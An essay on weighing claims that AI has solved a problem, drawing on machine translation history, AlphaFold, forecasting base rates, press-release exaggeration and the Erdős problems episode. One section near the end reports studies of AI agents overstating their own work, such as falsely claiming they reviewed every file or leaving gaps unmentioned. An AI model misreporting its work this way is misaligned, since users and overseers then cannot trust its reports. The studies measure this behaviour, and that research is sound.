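The saying that we overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run is useful because it reminds disappointed people that a late technology may still arrive. It is harder to treat as a law, because it doesn't specify who "we" are or when the long run starts, and people usually illustrate it with technologies that succeeded. Gartner's first hype cycle chart, from 1995, gives a less selective sample, though a tiny one. Mullany noted that speech recognition looked nearly ready on that chart but took decades longer to mature, which fits at least the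 first half of the saying. Emergent computing, also on the chart, has disappeared from public view, so the people who were excited about it overestimated it in the long run too. The Economist mentioned the prediction that everyone would have a 3D printer at home, which has not come true so far. A proper test would collect dated forecasts about technologies chosen before anyone knew whether they would succeed, and compare the errors at, say, 2 years and 20 years.

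The short-run half of the saying seems to describe Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code within six months. But no one can use the saying to tell in advance whether a missed forecast is early or wrong.

### What follows from "it is in the trough"

When a newspaper reports that a technology has entered the Trough of Disillusionment, The Economist's two estimates give a rough idea of its prospects. If 20 in every 100 technologies complete the whole cycle, and those 20 are the four in ten that climb out of the trough, then 50 must have fallen into it, and 30 of them never climb out. The other 50 never enter the trough, either because they spread without a crash or because they never attracted enough excitement to lead to disappointment.

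So the prediction that a technology will come back is wrong more often than not. Gerard complains that blockchain promoters use the curve to make this prediction, presenting each failure as a stage on the way to success. But dismissing a technology as only hype is wrong in about 40% of cases, too often to do it with confidence.

Raskino's estimate makes the trough look even less informative. If about 40% of all the innovations Gartner tracks reach the plateau, and about 40% of those in the trough recover, then learning that a technology is in the trough should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether it will become widely used. The two figures are about ten years apart and rest on different judgements, so their agreement may be partly luck. But neither supports treating the trough as good news or as proof that a technology will fail.

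Evidence about the particular technology does help. Fosdick's original article recommended looking for users who can say from experience that "it works, because it worked for us". Such users can exist even at the bottom of the curve, where Linden and Fenn observed that trials continue and some early adopters benefit. If a hospital has twice renewed its contract for a disappointing product, that is a better sign than the product's position on any chart. If a technology has no such customers after ten years and its supporters mostly talk about the hype cycle, it is probably one of the 30.

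A technology can also recover and reach the plateau by serving 30% of a small market well, even if its promoters promised to change everything. Raskino described how people once expected radio-frequency tags, small chips that a scanner can read at a distance, to have a huge variety of uses. The tags settled into narrower uses, such as tracking goods in warehouses and shops.

### The Economist's verdict on AI

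The Economist made its count to find out where AI was heading. Share prices of the Western companies leading the AI boom had fallen 15% from their peak the month before. Only 4.8% of American companies were using AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4% early in 2024. Gartner's analysts had a similar impression that year. ITP's *GenAI disillusion sets in, but new AI innovations creating buzz* reported that generative AI, which produces text and images, had passed the peak and was heading for the trough. The Economist accepted that AI could still revolutionise the world, but thought "easy come, easy go" was a better guide to its future than the hype cycle.

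The adoption figure was weak evidence either way. By Linden and Fenn's numbers, adoption below 5% is normal for a technology about to start its recovery, but a failing technology would also have adoption that low.

Two years later, expectations had risen far above their 2024 level. The Economist had put big technology firms' spending on AI models in the tens of billions of dollars. In October 2026, Fortune reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it for AI. Use had also spread, although Bengio and colleagues' national figures count people who use AI for anything, while The Economist's figure counted companies that use it in production. Progress inside companies was less even, and Aesop Academy (2026) cited surveys in which many corporate AI projects were still pilots. Anyone who took "losing hype" in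 2024 to mean that the boom was over was wrong. But the spending reflects investors' expectations, which could also be wrong.

Conflicting dates for The Economist's article have added to the confusion. Wikipedia's *Gartner hype cycle* dates it to 19 August 2024, but one copy is dated 12 November 2025. That copy has slightly different numbers, 5.1% of companies and a 10% fall in shares, but still places the market's peak "last month". In May 2026 the article drew nearly 2,900 votes on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and Aesop Academy took the renewed interest as a sign of growing doubts about AI's returns. Readers who trusted the later date would have believed that American companies were giving up on AI in late 2025, based on a survey from the summer of 2024.

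## Comparing the claim with earlier claims that AI had solved a problem

Since the 1950s, people have announced that a computer had done, or would soon do, something that needs human intelligence. The record of those announcements is a more relevant guide to a claim such as "coding is solved" than Gartner's charts, which mix AI with radio tags and 3D printers. Machine translation has the longest record. It went through a premature announcement, an official dismissal and a disputed claim of success, and had come close to success by 2026.

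### Machine translation in 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer, which printed English versions almost at once, including "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". The demonstration, a joint project of IBM and Georgetown University, made the front page of the New York Times. Newspapers quoted Léon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind it, as saying that electronic translation might well be an accomplished fact in important areas of several languages "five, perhaps three, years hence".

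Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, explained that the program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents. The rules used the neighbouring stem or ending to choose between the equivalents or to reverse the word order. For example, the program translated the stem *ugl-* as "angle" if the ending was *-a* and as "coal" if it was *-ya*.

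The team had picked the sentences, a little over 60, in advance. None contained a negative, asked a question or had more than one clause. Most were about organic chemistry, and with a bigger dictionary the rules could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same pattern. About 20 were on other subjects, such as law and military affairs. These impressed the journalists most, but Hutchins concluded that the team had written dictionary entries and codes for them that were useful only in this demonstration. When the Georgetown group got a large grant in 1956, it studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

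Every newspaper report mentioned how small the experiment was, so a careful reader in 1954 had the facts needed to discount the forecast. The evidence was that the program had passed a test whose questions the developers had chosen before they wrote the program.

### The ALPAC report of 1966

Over the next decade the US government spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work. Three of the agencies funding it asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). In its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, the committee concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that "none is in immediate prospect".

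People who read unedited machine translations of Russian physics papers worked 21% more slowly than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing the output helped, but the Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 words for edited machine translation, while outside translators charged $33.

ALPAC favoured continuing research on machine translation for the sake of science and did not call it impossible. It printed the opinion of Victor Yngve of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would some day be feasible and economical. Nelson (1967) noted in *Science* that the agencies had been growing more pessimistic and cutting funds for four or five years, so ALPAC didn't start the field's decline by itself.

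The committee was right about the near future, but it badly misjudged the demand. Plenty of translators were looking for work, so it wrote of meeting "some nonexistent need through nonexistent machine translation". It estimated that the country spent about $22 million a year on translation, which would buy roughly 700 million words at $30 per 1,000. In 2016 Google said that its free service was translating more than 100 billion words a day. Hardly anybody would have paid a person to translate most of that text. ALPAC had considered only the demand for translation at human translators' prices, but a technology that makes something almost free can create most of the demand for it.

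Dostert's prediction eventually came true, though the date depends on what counts as "important areas". By the early 1980s Canada's weather service was using a program called Météo to translate its forecasts into French. For general news, it took about 60 years.

### Microsoft's claim of human parity in 2018

In March 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that a Microsoft research system had matched professional translators. Human parity here means that a system scored as well as people on a given test, under that test's conditions. They defined it more exactly, saying that the machine reaches parity if raters' scores for its translations and for the human ones show no statistically significant difference.

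Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one English version and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and a professional translation 68.5, with at least 1,827 ratings each. Microsoft Translator and Google Translate, which the public could use, averaged 56.0 and 54.1. Another human translation, the official reference for the test, averaged only 62.1, so the result also depended on which human translation the system was compared with.

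Hassan and colleagues carefully noted that parity did not mean freedom from errors and did not automatically extend to other languages or subjects, and they published their data. But they defined parity as the absence of a significant difference, which is not evidence of equality. Having fewer ratings or more careless raters makes a difference harder to detect, and so makes parity easier to reach. In five of the six rounds of rating that Microsoft ran, the professional translation scored higher than every Microsoft system, though the differences were not statistically significant.

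A few months later Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested the same translations with professional translators instead of crowd workers. The professionals had nearly 14 years of experience on average. They saw the human and machine versions side by side, both as single sentences and as whole news articles, and picked the better one or called a tie. Four raters judged accuracy against the Chinese text, and four others saw only the English and judged how well it read.

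| What the raters judged | Human version preferred | Machine version preferred | Probability of so lopsided a result if neither were better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 86 | 103 | 24% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 104 | 74 | under 5% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 106 | 66 | under 1% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 99 | 44 | under 0.1% |

Microsoft's finding that its machine translation matched human translation held up on accuracy when expert raters judged isolated sentences. Few readers want isolated sentences, and the finding failed when the raters saw the whole article, because some errors only show up across sentences. In a six-sentence story about an app, the human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used three different names. The study was small and the raters often disagreed, but seeing the whole article shifted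 their ratings towards the human translation on both accuracy and fluency.

### Translation and translators in 2026

Machine translation has since improved so much that in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) the machine translations were more accurate than the human reference. Deciding which system is best has become the harder job. One standard method separated only one of eight systems from the rest, while a more detailed one sorted the same eight into seven distinct levels. The organisers of the field's main yearly contest had anticipated this. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) still described machine translation as "Not Solved Yet" in the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. A year later, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) used the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* to call for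 an end to easy test sets.

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built *Last Translation Benchmark* to find what is still hard for machine translation. Over 300 contributors supplied 3,456 inputs in 109 languages that leading systems got wrong, each with a written rule for recognising the error. For example, Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT‑5.6 Sol all translated "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech with a feminine word for nurse, although the record is for men. The collection contains only failures, so it can't show how often an ordinary user meets one, and isn't meant to. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the public still distrusts machine translation because a single critical mistake can destroy a user's trust.

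AI has greatly affected translators but doesn't seem to be replacing them so far. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026) reports figures that Peng Tianyang, head of a translation school in Beijing, took from a yearly survey of the Chinese industry. Machines alone do nearly 30% of the industry's tasks, people correct a machine's draft in about 40%, and 99.1% of professional translators work with AI. The industry's output fell in 2025, though that figure excludes technology companies that sell AI translation. The number of people in the trade, about 6.9 million, was still growing by 0.9% a year.

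Pay has held up less well. The four translators interviewed for 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026) described written work that used to pay 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters and now mostly pays 150 to 200. The older figure was for high-end work, and the pandemic and the retreat of foreign companies also hurt the trade, so AI probably caused only part of the fall. The cheap routine jobs that beginners used to learn on have nearly disappeared. But the head of a medical interpreting firm can now charge up to 8,000 yuan a day, compared with 3,500 in 2017.

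### Simon and Newell's four predictions

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, made four predictions at a 1957 meeting of operations researchers and published them the next year, as Simon (1998) recalled in an email. All four had a ten-year deadline. The passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) shows what they based these predictions on. One computer designed small electric motors, one played "a pretty fair game of checkers", several could play basic chess, and one composed music that a competent judge found interesting.

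| Prediction, due by 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s; the Riemann hypothesis followed in 2026 |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | In 1997 an audience took a piece by David Cope's program for real Bach; critics still argued |
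| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | It has not happened; psychologists still state most of their theories in words |

Chess has the clearest date, and it took 40 years instead of ten. The theorem is harder to date because the Robbins conjecture mattered to few people outside its field. The Riemann hypothesis is as important as any theorem, but Alpöge guided Claude through much of the work, and Bernhard Riemann had already stated the hypothesis. A strict judge who requires the computer to think of the theorem as well as prove it would accept neither.

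Unlike the other predictions, the one about psychology required thousands of psychologists to change how they worked, so better computers could not make it true. The idea had some merit, since many cognitive psychologists did start to describe the mind as a processor of information. But the forecast that psychologists would adopt it was based on a few clever programs.

Calling all four predictions "wrong" leaves out much of this. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, an entry in an anonymous online list of failed AI forecasts, marks the chess prediction as incorrect and closed. The prediction did get the date wrong, but a grandmaster who concluded in 1968 that computers would never play well would also have been wrong.

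### AlphaFold and the protein-folding problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested how well programs can predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone. The organisers use proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so no competitor can know the answers.

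CASP scores a prediction by laying it over the measured structure and counting what share of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring amino acids are a little under 4 ångströms apart. The score is the average of the four shares, so a prediction with 80%, 92%, 98% and 100% would score 92.5. The organisers informally regard a score of about 90 as comparable with a laboratory result.

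In November 2020 AlphaFold 2, from Google's AI company DeepMind, scored a median of 92.4 across all the targets and 87.0 on the hardest group, where the best programs had scored about 40 until a few years before. DeepMind called it a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in its headline. John Moult, who helped to found CASP, told *Nature* that "in some sense the problem is solved".

DeepMind's claim that AlphaFold had solved the protein-folding problem was true in one sense when DeepMind made it. AlphaFold could predict the stable shape of a single protein chain, usually one with known relatives in other species, to roughly laboratory accuracy in about two-thirds of cases. It did not explain how a chain finds its shape, which many biologists had also meant by "the folding problem". It also could not reliably predict how proteins move, how a small mutation changes them, or how they fit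 together with drugs and with one another. DeepMind and others have since made progress on some of this. For example, AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts the structures of complexes of proteins with DNA and small molecules.

Researchers have since measured how complete and accurate AlphaFold's predictions are. When DeepMind applied AlphaFold to nearly every human protein in 2021, it made confident predictions for 58% of the amino acids. Many of the rest are in stretches with no fixed shape. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues found that confident predictions typically differed from high-quality laboratory structures by 1.0 ångström, compared with 0.6 ångström between two laboratory structures of the same protein in different crystals. Their paper's title called the predictions "valuable hypotheses" that speed up experiments but do not replace them.

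AlphaFold seems to have helped biologists. By 2022 DeepMind had published more than 200 million predicted structures, about a thousand times as many as laboratories had produced in half a century. An analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new *experimental* structures. Labs that adopted it may already have been growing faster, so AlphaFold probably didn't cause all of that difference. But if it had made experiments pointless, its users would have submitted fewer experimental structures.

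AlphaFold's results in drug discovery are mixed. Felix Wong and colleagues used its structures of bacterial proteins to predict which antibacterial compounds bind to which proteins, and did no better than chance. Using laboratory structures did not help either, so the fault lay in the software that fits molecules to proteins. Jiankun Lyu and colleagues then searched for molecules that bind to two human receptors, and found about as many with AlphaFold's models as with experimental structures. But finding a molecule that binds is an early step. Most drug candidates fail later, in trials on patients, because they don't work well enough or do harm, and knowing a protein's shape does little to prevent that. A drug whose design began with a 2021 prediction would normally still be in trials in 2026, so the absence of such drugs from pharmacies is not yet evidence against AlphaFold.

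### A study of 95 predictions

Single cases are easy to cherry-pick, so a larger collection is better. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Experts disagreed widely, and Armstrong and Sotala reported that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from older predictions that had already failed. If people say "about 20 years" in every decade, we learn little about AI from that prediction.

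Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts found a mistake in the comparison between experts and non-experts. The published data had no column for who was an expert, and the comparison had instead used a column about how each person arrived at the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake. The clustering at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that comparison.

The sample is also a problem, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to announce a date than people who expect it in a century. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists, and most put human-level machines later than 2014. He surveyed about ten times as many people as made the well-known early forecasts, but the collection counts his survey as roughly one prediction. Many of the 95 dates were also still in the future in 2012, so their resemblance to failed predictions did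 not prove that they would fail.

### Turning cases into a base rate

None of the five dated forecasts, one by Dostert and four by Simon and Newell, came true on time. A common way to turn such a count into a probability is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1 in 7, or 14%. But Simon and Newell's four forecasts came from one lecture, and whatever made them too hopeful about chess probably made them too hopeful about music. If those four count as one case, the same method gives 1 in 4. Both estimates are low, and both rest on very little data.

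The choice of comparison class matters more than the arithmetic. It should use only features that people could see on the day of the announcement. "Overhyped claims" is a useless class because nobody knows the members until later. These features do most of the work:

- Whether the speaker reports something done or forecasts something to come.
- Who chose the test. CASP's organisers chose AlphaFold's, while Dostert's team chose its own sentences.
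- How far the words go beyond the test, for example from news sentences to "translation".

On these features, AlphaFold belongs with the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since in both cases outsiders could check a finished result against a standard that the developers had not set. Claims of that kind have a good record when read narrowly. Dostert's forecast belongs with the promises that everybody would have self-driving cars within a few years. If two classes seem fair, it is better to work out both base rates and keep the range than to pick the class that gives the expected answer.

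Any list compiled from memory will contain too many failures. People retell missed forecasts, like Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, but rarely mention a program that learned to read postcodes and still does. Suppose that 60 of 200 claims were false, and that people remember half of the false ones but only a tenth of the true ones. They remember 30 failures and 14 successes, so they think 68% of such claims fail when the true figure is 30%. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) were more careful in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, but they also chose their five cases for their fame, though these included two well-known sceptics, Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle. The remedy is a list made before the results were known, such as all the entries in one year's contest or every AI claim in one year of a newspaper. Such a list will also include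 the forecasters who expected too little, whom people forget even faster.

A base rate also has to specify a deadline. None of the five dated forecasts came true by its deadline, but four have come true since, at least on a fair reading. Saying that such claims are usually late is very different from saying that they are usually false. The delays of the 1950s forecasts are also a poor guide to delays today. Amodei's forecast about code missed its date too, but it was nearly true eight months later.

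Which summary to use depends on how far ahead the person asking has to plan. A Russian translator aged 50 in 1954 could safely have ignored Dostert's forecast for the rest of her career. A student who began a translation degree in 2019, reassured by 65 years of missed forecasts, would have been looking for a first job just as entry-level work was disappearing.

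## Tracing the announcement back to its evidence

Headlines rarely include the details that place a claim in the right comparison class, such as who chose the test. To find them, a reader has to trace the claim from the headline to the news story, then to the press release or social media post, and finally to the paper, data or code. The wording often gets stronger on the way from the evidence to the headline.

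### Press releases and news stories

Suppose researchers find that wine drinkers get a certain cancer more often than other people, and they write in their paper that drinking wine "is associated with" the cancer. The university's press officer writes that wine "can increase" the risk, and a journalist drops the "can". These small changes turn an association into a claim that wine raises the risk of cancer, but the association could exist even if wine were harmless and wine drinkers just smoked more.

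In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) measured how often press releases and news stories exaggerate health research. They collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. They graded how directly each text advised readers to change their behaviour, how strongly it claimed a cause when the study had found only a correlation, and whether it applied results from animals or cells to people. A press release or news story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

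| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated, after an exaggerated release | News stories that exaggerated, after an accurate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

By these figures, about three-quarters of the exaggeration in the news was already in the press release. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and journalists may have exaggerated the same findings independently. But journalists write many of these stories from the release, so the release is the most likely source. The universities also seem to have gained little from exaggerating. Of the releases that exaggerated a causal claim, 57% led to at least one news story,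 compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Press officers can evidently exaggerate less, because *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found that this kind of exaggeration later became less common.

In AI research, much of the exaggeration is already in the papers. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) found that sensational words in abstracts at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, much faster than in other fields. *Position* (2026) found that most comparisons between top models lacked the statistical support implied by the common claim that a new model is "state of the art". It recommends "ranks first on this benchmark" instead. Papers also promise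 benefits to society. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) found in *Dead Zone of Accountability* that researchers usually support these promises only with numbers such as benchmark scores.

Claims can also be broadened in ways that make AI look worse. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimated that 52.5% of abstracts in studies evaluating AI generalise from the model tested to "AI" as a whole. A newspaper could then report that AI fails at clinical diagnosis when the researchers had tested only GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, with no tools or web search and its reasoning switched off. A reader who dismisses AI because of that story makes the same mistake as one who believes a vendor's headline.

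Chatbot summaries of a paper may overgeneralise its findings, just as news reports can. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 chatbot summaries with the original texts. The odds of a summary generalising too broadly were nearly five times as high for chatbots as for human writers, and most of the chatbots overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Newer models may do better.

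### Ten "unsolved" problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website and marks each one as open or solved. In autumn 2025 a mathematician called Sawhney put a problem marked open into ChatGPT, which pointed him to a paper that had already solved it. According to Scientific American, he then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and together they found lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

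eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) follows what happened next on the social network X. On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search", because it had "solved" problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". This was a boast, but it told readers exactly what the model had done. Sellke followed with the larger result, ten problems that were "listed as open" and significant partial progress on 11 others. This was also true, since Bloom's website did list them as open, though a reader had to notice the word "listed".

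Then Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been "open for decades". He had treated the problems' status on a website as their status in mathematics. The word "found" made this confusion easier, because it can mean either working out a solution or looking one up. The Decoder criticised Bubeck for using the same ambiguous phrase even though he knew what the model had contributed.

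Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, reported that Weil deleted his post and that OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised. A reader with no mathematics could have caught the error by asking who had listed the problems as open and what that person meant by "open".

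The smaller claim was still worth announcing. GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom, the specialist who maintains the list, had overlooked, and he called its searching "already useful and impressive enough". According to Scientific American, AI tools helped to get about 100 problems on the site marked as solved over the following months, mostly by finding old papers.

### The Erdős problems that AI did solve

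This episode suggested that AI could search for proofs but not produce them, which was a fair description in October 2025 but out of date within months. At the time, Nusca thought GPT-5 a better search engine but hardly the next Gauss, and eWeek reported the mathematician Terence Tao's view that AI's real power in mathematics lay in speeding up routine work.

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes another false alarm. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had used AI to solve problem 333. A few hours later somebody pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. But on 4 January 2026 the pair got a solution to problem 728 from GPT‑5.2 Pro, and nobody could find an earlier one. In May they co-authored a paper with Tao and others that resolved problem 1196.

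Unlike these problems, the next one was famous. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, among *n* points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can't grow much faster than *n*. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a counterexample, using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, perhaps the field's most selective journal, "without any hesitation". On 1 August OpenAI announced solutions to three more Erdős problems.

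Bloom, who had corrected Weil, now gives AI full credit. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, he and Adamczewski call the solutions to the unit distance problem (number 90) and to problems 146 and 183 a "watershed moment" because all three problems were famous and mathematicians had written many papers about them. They add that many of the other problems AI has solved were obscure and had solutions that only slightly modified well-known techniques.

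Tao said in a lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not", so readers learn how many problems AI solved but not how many it tried. Some groups have reported both numbers. A team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 conjectures marked open, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Another DeepMind team solved nine of the 353 problems it tried.

Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures in advance, all still open in August 2026 and interesting enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra solved two, numbers 74 and 126, and four other leading models solved none. In further attempts, which brought the total cost to more than $220,000, Astra also settled numbers 1, 548 and 571.

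Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of numbers in which every selection has a different sum. One such set is 1, 2, 4, 8, whose largest number is half of 2⁴. Erdős asked whether the largest number in any such set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra showed that it need not be. Sixty-three of the 68 conjectures remained open, so AI can solve some of the best problems on Bloom's site but not yet most of them.

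### How far to trust insiders

Bubeck, Sellke and Weil all worked for OpenAI and stood to gain from good news about GPT-5, but Bubeck and Sellke described its work accurately. A reader who ignored everything from OpenAI would have avoided the false claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but would also have missed a useful research tool.

Insiders often know things that nobody else can. When OpenAI announced that its model had solved the unit distance problem, outsiders could not even use the model. But companies also benefit from breakthroughs, and Garland (2026), in *An AI Breakthrough Just Solved An 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, considers that a good reason to ask for proof. Critics can have interests too. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival Google DeepMind, called the Erdős episode "embarrassing", but that was only an opinion. Bloom's reply was better evidence because he knew what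 "open" meant on his own site.

Journalists don't always quote someone outside the company. *Disappointment or hype?* studied three leading American newspapers and found that coverage was cautious overall, but more positive in tone when only developers or vendors talked about their own tools. A story that quotes nobody outside the company is therefore more like a press release than it looks.

A good test is whether the speaker would have said the same thing if the claim were false. An executive will call a new model "a huge step forward" either way, so the remark is nearly worthless as evidence. A statement that goes against the speaker's interests is better evidence. Before the Riemann proof, Anthropic published a partial result that Claude had found about the zeta function, the object at the centre of the hypothesis, and wrote that Claude "couldn't resolve the Riemann hypothesis itself".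 The company had an incentive to claim more, so readers could take the smaller claim seriously.

How close the speaker was to the work also matters. Sellke had done the searches himself, while Weil was passing on a colleague's result. People who repeat a finding often don't know which of its qualifications are essential, and qualifications are the first words cut when a post has to be short.

A precise statement in a formal document usually deserves more trust than a remark in an interview. Several people read the document before release, and some of them will object to a claim they know is wrong. The document normally defines what it counts, and anyone can quote it against the company later. If the company wrote it for investors, a false figure can also lead to a lawsuit. In an interview, the speaker answers a loose question from memory, and nobody asks what a percentage is measuring. Amodei's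 forecast that AI would write 90% of code needed months of clarification, whereas Anthropic's later written figure covered merged code in a stated month.

Formality alone is not enough, since the universities' press releases were formal too. A company also chooses which figures to publish, so a precise number can be true and still be the most flattering one available. But a reader can at least test a precise number, or ask for the figures the company left out. If executives repeat a striking figure in interviews for a year and the company never publishes it with a definition, the figure probably wouldn't hold up if the company defined it.

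### AI agents overstate their own work

Increasingly, an AI agent gives the first account of a result, and someone who did not watch the work passes it on. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues tested whether such accounts are accurate in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). Their test, OverclaimBench, gives agents five tasks that require reviewing a set of files, such as deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. They recorded every command to see which files each agent had opened, and counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line of it.

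Across 12 models and 1,140 runs, the agents left at least one file unopened 67.9% of the time. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, or more than half of all runs, the final report was misleading because the agent either falsely claimed a complete review (52.8%) or didn't mention the gap (27.5%). Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%.

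Smyth and colleagues made the jobs long and scattered the evidence across many files, partly because simpler jobs did not reliably produce the behaviour. The behaviour is probably less common in everyday tasks. But every job was possible, and all the files fitted within the amount of text each model could handle at once.

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used less artificial tasks, 178 requests that scientists had sent to a commercial research assistant. Nine models carried out each request, and three AI judges examined the 1,602 results, including the files each run produced. The judges marked overclaiming, the most common fault, in 31.4% of their assessments, but they often disagreed. At least one judge found it in 54.4% of runs, while all three found it in only 12.9%. The true rate could be anywhere in that range, or outside it if the judges all make the same mistakes.

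Brueckner and colleagues work for K-Dense, which sells the research assistant. They ran the models without the company's own tools, so K-Dense has some interest in the models looking weak. That interest doesn't explain the large differences between models, though. With the same tasks and judges, two of the nine were marked for overclaiming in fewer than 10% of their assessments, and two in more than 44%.

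If a company announces that its agents reviewed 4,000 contracts, the agents' summary is poor evidence that they did. The log of which files they opened is much better evidence and is easy to check. Mathematicians face a similar problem. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people post papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read. AI wrote the proofs, checked them and wrote the text, he said.

### What a proof checker checks

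Readers can avoid most of this weighing of sources when a mathematical claim has a computer-checked proof, such as Alpöge's. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, confirms that each step follows from the previous ones and from a few basic axioms, so the author's honesty and reputation don't affect the outcome.

Mathematicians have begun to wait for Lean, a program that checks proofs, to verify their results before they announce them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and stated its results in Lean. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related questions with Alpöge, published three results that Lean had verified. Computational Complexity (2026) reported that he held back another until Lean had finished checking it.

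Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people think the theorem means, so a person has to. Small conventions can change the meaning completely. For example, when Lean subtracts whole numbers, the result never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The statement "for every *n* there is a prime *p* such that *n* − *p* = 0" is therefore trivially true in Lean's whole-number arithmetic, because any prime larger than *n* will do, but it is false in ordinary arithmetic, where it would make every number prime. A careless translation could make a hard conjecture just as trivial, and Lean would correctly accept the proof.

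This has caused ambiguity on Bloom's site. Problem 741 involves the density of a set, roughly the share of all whole numbers it contains, and mathematicians define density in several ways. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that a DeepMind agent disproved one reading of the first part of the problem and proved another, while a third is still open. Someone who knew only that "Lean verified the solution" would not know which question the agent had answered.

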